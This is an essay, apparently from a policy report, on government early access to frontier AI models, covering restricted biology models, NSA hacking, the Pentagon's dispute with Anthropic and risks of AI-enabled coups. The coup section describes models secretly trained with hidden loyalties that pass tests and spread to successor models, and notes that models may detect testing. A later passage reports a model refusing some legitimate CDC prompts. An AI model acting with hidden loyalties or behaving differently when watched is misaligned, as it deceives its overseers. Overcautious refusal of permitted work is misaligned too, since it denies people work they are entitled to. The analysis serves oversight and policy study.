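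Defenders could use AI to plan measures that work against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air, without knowing which virus comes next. Installing the equipment in schools and hospitals would still take years.

### Who gets the restricted biology models

Anthropic has been more restrictive in biology than in cybersecurity. When it released Fable 5 to the public in June, it set the filter to catch almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model could give a malicious user significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere.

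Anthropic argues that useful and harmful biology are often hard to tell apart. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A filter that blocked everything dangerous would block this work too.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut biology-related interruptions by about 85%. Doctors and students benefited most. A doctor can now ask Fable 5 to interpret a laboratory result, but questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to an Opus model. Someone developing a vaccine therefore needs vetted access to use Anthropic's best model.

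Members of Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government, get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow professional research in the life sciences, while the safeguards in other areas stay in place. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by August, about four months after Project Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview. In September, it offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organizations, which is a serious limitation because an outbreak can start anywhere. Researchers can now apply for that model's successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

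Looser safeguards may matter more to these researchers than a stronger model. On Anthropic's test of designing new binders, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while the weaker Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. If the gap is similarly small on other biological tasks, Anthropic could help many scientists by giving them Opus with fewer restrictions and reserving Mythos for a smaller group.

OpenAI moved sooner, offering GPT-Rosalind, a model specialized in life sciences, to selected US companies in April and to eligible organizations worldwide in September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules to prevent misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure setting. Moderna was among the first customers.

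| Program | Who is eligible | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life science professionals and organizations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organizations worldwide that meet OpenAI's research, governance and security conditions | OpenAI's specialized model |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organizations that explain their planned use | OpenAI's general models for legitimate biology work |
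| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified academic, nonprofit, company and government-affiliated teams worldwide that build defensive tools | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind and help with launching the tool |
| Government access to GPT-Rosalind | Selected US and allied agencies with approved public health or biodefense missions | GPT-Rosalind |

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organizations that don't need its most capable biology model. The company also has an arrangement for selected institutions with service agreements. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for well-intentioned researchers.

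None of the programs offers much to a small health department that has no scientists to use such a model. The department could benefit only indirectly, through a better test or an earlier warning from a national agency, much as a small water utility benefits through its security vendor.

### What public agencies have done with them

Public evidence that agencies have used these models to protect anyone is thin. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to federal agencies in late May, as Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reported. OpenAI's announcement describes plans:

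- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, was examining how AI could help it choose candidates for vaccines and treatments and connect computer simulations with experiments.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to add GPT-Rosalind to a system for screening altered enzymes, partly to develop treatments and study new threats.
- CEPI was getting access for its 100-day goal, including work on vaccines against an Ebola outbreak then under way.

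These are suitable organizations. A few months is too short to expect a new vaccine, but it is long enough to report smaller results, such as how many candidates Livermore tested or whether CEPI's staff made any decision sooner. The CDC's faster research reviews are the closest thing to a public result, but OpenAI hasn't shown that the reviews changed the response to an outbreak.

Anthropic has also announced plans to give researchers at the Department of Energy, which oversees Livermore, access to Claude and to engineers who can build tools for them. Those plans cover science in general, not biodefense specifically. The June 2 order's early access for government isn't specific to biodefense either, because a model qualifies only through its cyber capabilities.

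The evidence from cybersecurity is better, though flawed. Anthropic's ledger lists thousands of findings that outsiders will eventually be able to check, and biology has nothing comparable. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses in a country's defenses would help an attacker. But an agency could safely publish how long it took, with and without the model, to develop a test for a harmless stand-in virus.

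### Controls on specialized biology tools

Biologists also use software other than general-purpose chatbots. Restricting access to Mythos 5.1 doesn't restrict the open-source programs it used to design its binders, which anyone can download. These programs may become easier to use as general models improve, because a model can run them for someone who lacks the training.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, has proposed managed access for specialized biological AI tools. As in the IAPS framework for cybersecurity, riskier tools would have stricter checks on users. A program that predicts the shape of ordinary proteins could stay open to everyone, while the developer of a riskier one might check each user's institution and purpose.

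Developers would need to know which tools are risky. A 2025 index by RAND, a research organization, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rates biological AI tools by their potential for misuse. Many of the tools it rated most worrying were already open to anyone. Managed access can't restrict copies that people already have, so it is mainly useful for unreleased tools. It also costs money that a university laboratory giving away its software may not have.

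Another option is stricter limits on training AI with sensitive biological data, which over 100 scientists want, according to Axios. This might work better than it did in cybersecurity, where Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks and its model still became good at hacking. Exploits are widely available online, whereas some of the most sensitive biological data comes from a few laboratories that could control who gets it.

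### Slow repair as a reason for restriction and for haste

People who want tight restrictions point out that society can't repair biological damage quickly. A hospital can restore its files after a criminal breaks into its computers with a public model's help, but if a model helps someone start an epidemic, many people may die before a vaccine exists. Anthropic used this reasoning when it blocked nearly all biology questions on Fable 5, even though it expected this to frustrate many harmless users.

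Defenses against biological threats take a long time to develop, which is also a reason to give defenders early access. An agency that needs a year to develop a vaccine can't wait an extra six months for its tools. OpenAI argues that the institutions that prevent, detect and respond to biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats.

The two arguments mostly concern different users, so a developer can act on both by restricting the public model and giving public health agencies the full one early. They conflict over users who fall between these groups, such as university scientists and small biotechnology companies. These users do much of the work on vaccines and tests, but some of them also have the skills to do serious harm.

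Checking identity and credentials is less reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity. In September, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), a physician, stresses in the commentary *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked these users voluntarily and that the law provides no such protection. The work may have been innocent, but a scientific degree doesn't prove that it was. US intelligence agencies also believe that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs, and a state laboratory could supply excellent credentials.

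Vetting should therefore cover the project and the institution's oversight as well as the person. Anthropic also monitors what Mythos users do and by default keeps their data for 30 days. Drug companies may be reluctant to leave unpatented designs on Anthropic's servers for that long. Anthropic is introducing a system that monitors data stored by the customer, which should make the monitoring easier to accept.

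An attacker can use a new software exploit within minutes, but someone with dangerous biological knowledge still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Acquiring each of these takes time and gives others a chance to notice, so defenders have an advantage in biology that they lack in software. That advantage may shrink, since Anthropic has already previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment. The evidence on how much AI helps novices with laboratory work is mixed, and Anthropic's tests in September found that Mythos 5.1 was still below the company's next level of biological and chemical risk.

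On balance, the arguments for restricting public models and for giving capable agencies early access are both stronger in biology than in software. Screening companies, surveillance teams and test makers should probably get access first, because they can turn a few months' lead into working defenses. Vaccine developers need access too, but they will benefit much less unless governments also pay for prototype vaccines, trial networks and factories before an outbreak.

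Agencies could measure the benefit by simulating an outbreak. Two teams would receive the same data, released day by day, but only one would have the restricted model. The organizers would record when each team raised the alarm, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took to propose a test that worked in the laboratory. They should invent the outbreak or use unpublished data, because a model trained on accounts of a real outbreak, such as COVID-19, could recall what happened instead of working it out from the data.

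## What early access does to the power of governments

A government agency that gets a restricted model to protect hospitals can also use it to break into a foreign ministry or search its own citizens' messages. Identity checks keep out many criminals but don't prevent this, because the agency is who it says it is and may have legal authority for much of what it does. If the agency gets the model in secret and before anyone else, outsiders may be unable to notice misuse or defend themselves against it.

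Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take this worry further than most, arguing in *AI-enabled coups*, a Forethought paper, that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Until now, a coup has needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the parliament. A commander later testified that he had been told to drag lawmakers out and hadn't done it. Within hours, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

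### How AI could help someone seize power

Davidson and colleagues describe three mechanisms, the first of which is that AI could replace people who might refuse orders. Suppose a security service wants to read ten messages a day from each of a million people. If an analyst can read 500 a day, the service needs 20,000 analysts, and one of them may go to a newspaper. If a model reads the messages instead, the service needs only the few people who run the model. Armed drones that choose their own targets would reduce the need for soldiers in the same way. If such systems obey whoever leads the organization, the leader no longer has to persuade people to carry out orders.

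Hidden loyalties are harder to detect. Someone who controls a model's training could train it to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. If AI systems then help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Most people who could do this are employed by AI companies, so the danger concerns executives at least as much as officials.

Of the ways AI could help a group take over, exclusive access is the closest to early access. A group that alone has AI better than the top human experts at hacking, weapons design, persuasion or strategy could use it to gain more power, until the group is strong enough to take over.

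A month of exclusive access to Mythos Preview would not have let anyone take over a country. But hacking is probably the skill on that list in which models have advanced furthest, and a governing party could do great damage with hacking alone, for instance by reading the opposition's email before an election. Open-weight models have caught up within four to seven months, which limits how long a government can have such an advantage. If an agency already has a model, delaying its public release prolongs the advantage, whatever the reason for the delay. The NSA reportedly led a review that rejected or pulled back several models in 2026.

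### The NSA both defends and attacks

In July, the NSA restored the name Tailored Access Operations to its elite unit for hacking foreign systems and partly reversed a 2016 reform that had merged offensive work into broader directorates, according to *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Matishak, 2026). Tim Kosiba, the deputy director who led the change, used to work in the unit.

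Little is publicly known about whether the NSA uses frontier models in cyberattacks. In June, the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use Mythos. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, took this to mean that the agency was already using the model in attacks. But Сизов (2026), in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, found it unclear whether the NSA was using Mythos or the engineers in hacking operations.

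Anthropic's rules would probably have allowed the Pentagon to use early access for hacking. By January 2026, the company's usage policy for the Pentagon's work permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Any check Anthropic placed on the military therefore didn't cover hacking.

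When an agency like the NSA finds a software flaw, it has to choose between defense and attack. If it tells the vendor, everyone can get a patch, including the foreign army it wants to spy on. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can use it, but hospitals at home stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. The NSA kept one Windows flaw secret for years and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue, which leaked in 2017. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but many organizations hadn't installed it. A month after the leak, the WannaCry malware spread using the exploit and disrupted hospitals across Britain.

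The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies, including Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and the CIA. The NSA runs the board's secretariat. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how useful it is for spying. It tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. If it decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year. Agreements with foreign or private partners can exempt a flaw from this process.

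The process may not be able to handle as many flaws as AI can find. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process and did not say how many it kept secret. If an agency found a tenth as many flaws as Anthropic has reported to open-source projects, the board would have about 500 to decide on.

AI should push these decisions toward disclosure, because a secret flaw is useful only until someone else finds it, and other models are increasingly likely to. But if a model can easily find replacements, an agency might instead keep hundreds of flaws, assuming some will stay secret. A reasonable rule would require agencies to send the vendor every flaw they find during early access within 30 days, unless the board votes to keep it. Companies and the public accept early access for the sake of defense, so an agency that wants to use a flaw for attack should have to argue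 for the exception.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Military and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In both kinds of work, AI could replace people who might refuse an order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another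 supplier.

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold veto power over his department. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the limits. Calling Anthropic a danger to national security is hard to reconcile with treating its services as essential to it.

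Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. The formal designation followed in early March. On the morning Anthropic received it, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the four-page justification for it, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

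Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that, at a December meeting, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans.

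Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to pause the designation while the case continued |
| August 27 | Federal district court in California | Found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation under the other law by 2 to 1 |
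| October 13 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The California court found that the government had mostly abandoned its argument about tampering. After delivering a model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining claim, that it couldn't trust Anthropic, rested largely on the company's public criticism. The court found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage when they were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. It accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but ruled that the Pentagon couldn't punish Anthropic for speaking out. It also found that Hegseth had violated the law he relied on, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

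The appeals court gave the government more deference from the start. In April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer argued Anthropic might invent new red lines later.

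The same two judges formed the majority in September and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. CCIA, a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

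The request was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government treats Anthropic inconsistently. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems, but civilian agencies buy it at a discount, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has been using Mythos.

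### A check on the state or a private veto?

Anthropic's supporters believe it refused to help with uses of AI that the law didn't yet adequately address. A surveillance program can be legal and still be dangerous, especially if Congress wrote the law when watching everyone was impractical. A supplier may also know better than a general when its product is likely to fail. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, as did retired senior officers and 149 former judges.

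The Pentagon's defenders object that nobody elected Amodei. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide how the country fights, and can vote them out if they decide badly. A company that adds its own conditions answers to its owners. If the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic for an exception during an attack, a private executive would be making a military decision. Anthropic's values appeal to many people who dislike this administration, but another company might use the same power to refuse to enforce civil rights law.

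Both sides exaggerate how much power Anthropic had. A supplier has a real veto only if nobody else can do the work, and by Hegseth's own account, the military had many other vendors. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time that the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Anthropic was also a weak check on the state, because the Pentagon could buy elsewhere what Anthropic refused to sell. Even while its contract lasted, Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or stop uses that broke the company's bans.

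The government showed much greater power. It could have canceled Anthropic's contract and chosen another supplier, which even the California court would have accepted. Instead, it tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. The company told the court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Other AI companies will presumably remember this when an agency asks for early access or for fewer safeguards.

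If Anthropic or another company had the only model good enough for a task, the objection to a private veto would be much stronger. Early access makes that situation more likely, because the newest model may briefly have no rival. Congress could largely settle the matter by legislating limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Companies would then have less reason to impose their own limits, and the Pentagon couldn't escape the legal limits by changing suppliers.

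### Which countries get access

Foreign governments depend on American companies for early access and also need Washington's permission. After the June export controls, some foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longer than some American ones to regain access to Mythos 5. In September, the US government reportedly asked AI companies to let American agencies test new models before Britain's AISI does.

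Delaying AISI's tests would also hurt people outside Britain. AISI publishes many of its results, whereas the US government hasn't published even its testing framework. If AISI gets a model a month later, everyone who relies on its reports may have to wait too. American officials could reasonably answer that each extra tester increases the risk of a leak. But AISI has already tested several of the strongest models, so it should be among the last testers to drop for that reason.

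Richer allies have otherwise done fairly well, but most of the world's countries probably had no member in Project Glasswing even after it expanded in June. OpenAI's $1 billion program and Anthropic's strongest biology model also went to American organizations first.

A health ministry in a poor country without early access still benefits from fixes to shared software. But to search its own systems for vulnerabilities, it may have to use an open-weight model, and the best of those come from China. This gives the US government a self-interested reason to share early access more widely.

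Some governments spy on journalists and dissidents, so it would be risky to give every government the strongest models or details of unpatched flaws. It would be safer to give national cyber response teams each patch as soon as it exists, with clear instructions, and to pay for engineers to help install it. This would help protect a hospital in a dictatorship without giving the police there a hacking tool.

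### What happens if governments go without

Keeping frontier models from governments wouldn't prevent anyone from abusing them. AI companies would still have the strongest models, including some they haven't released, and officials would know less about what those models could do. Davidson and colleagues worry about abuse by the leaders of AI companies as well as by heads of state. If an executive gave a model a hidden loyalty, a government without technical staff or access to the model would be unlikely to discover it.

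Michael's fear of hidden biases deserves more attention than his case against Anthropic. The company can't change a model after delivering it, but someone could still have trained a hidden loyalty into it beforehand. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each Claude model before use by giving it prompts that resemble real work. A model that misbehaved only in rare circumstances could pass such tests, and models may recognize when someone is testing them. Every supplier's models carry this risk, so it makes sense to test them all more thoroughly, and government needs experts and early access to do so.

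Rival states would also keep their own models. If American agencies had to wait for a public release, they might face a Chinese hacking campaign without the best tools for finding and stopping it. This is a good argument for giving American defenders early access, but it doesn't justify uses that do nothing to stop foreign hackers, such as watching American protesters with AI.

These replies show that governments need access, but their early access doesn't have to be exclusive. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several groups so that no small group has them alone. An agency planning to abuse a model would have to be more careful if Congress's investigators and outside defenders had the same model and could work out what abuses it made possible.

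### Safeguards against abuse

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Officials changing the limits quietly | Someone still has to check whether the agency follows them |
| Legislative oversight | Secret programs that no outside elected official knows about | Lawmakers rely on what the agency tells them |
| Logs and independent audits | Misuse that leaves a record | An agency may control its own logs, and auditors arrive after the harm |
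| Access for courts and watchdogs | Agencies being the only ones who understand the model | More users mean more chances of theft |
| Models that refuse unlawful orders | A leader replacing reluctant people with AI | The model may misjudge the law or lack the facts |

Published rules are the least burdensome safeguard, because an agency can keep its targets and methods secret while still telling the public what rules it follows. For example, it could disclose that its staff need a warrant to use a model on Americans' messages, or that a person must approve every lethal strike. Congress should write the most important rules into law, since a president can quickly change a policy.

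Lawmakers can enforce rules only if they know what agencies do. The intelligence committees can receive classified briefings, but they have few people who could tell whether a briefing about a new model leaves something out. When a company gives an executive agency early access, Congress could require it to give the same model on the same day to a small team with security clearances at the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. A team of ten would add some risk that the model is stolen, but much less than the hundreds of organizations already in the companies' programs.

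Courts work well when somebody knows enough to sue. The California judge obtained the government's records and found its reasons weak, but this took six months, and Anthropic is a rich company with excellent lawyers. A person under secret surveillance doesn't know there is anything to challenge. Courts could still help if judges who approve surveillance warrants had independent experts to tell them what a model can extract from the data.

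Logs would help in cases that nobody knows to bring to court. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, already gives prompts a risk score and records it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't see the scores, and the system can't block anything. Congress could have the scores sent to an inspector general, who works inside the government but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. An auditor could then investigate a burst of high-risk prompts without giving a private company a say in military operations. An agency could still evade this by running an open-weight model on computers that don't keep logs, so auditors would also have to check which models it runs.

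Refusal by the model is the only safeguard in the table that could stop an abuse while it is happening. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. But legality often depends on facts the model can't check. An official could lie about having a warrant, or split an illegal plan into harmless-looking tasks. Models can also refuse legitimate work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts, and government lawyers later cited this repeatedly against Anthropic.

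Models delivered to the Pentagon should refuse a short list of flagrant acts, such as helping troops detain a legislature, secretly switching off an audit log or giving another model a hidden loyalty. Congress could set the list, and the Pentagon could test each model against it before accepting delivery. Because a delivered model doesn't change, a commander would know in advance what it would refuse and wouldn't have to call the developer during an operation.
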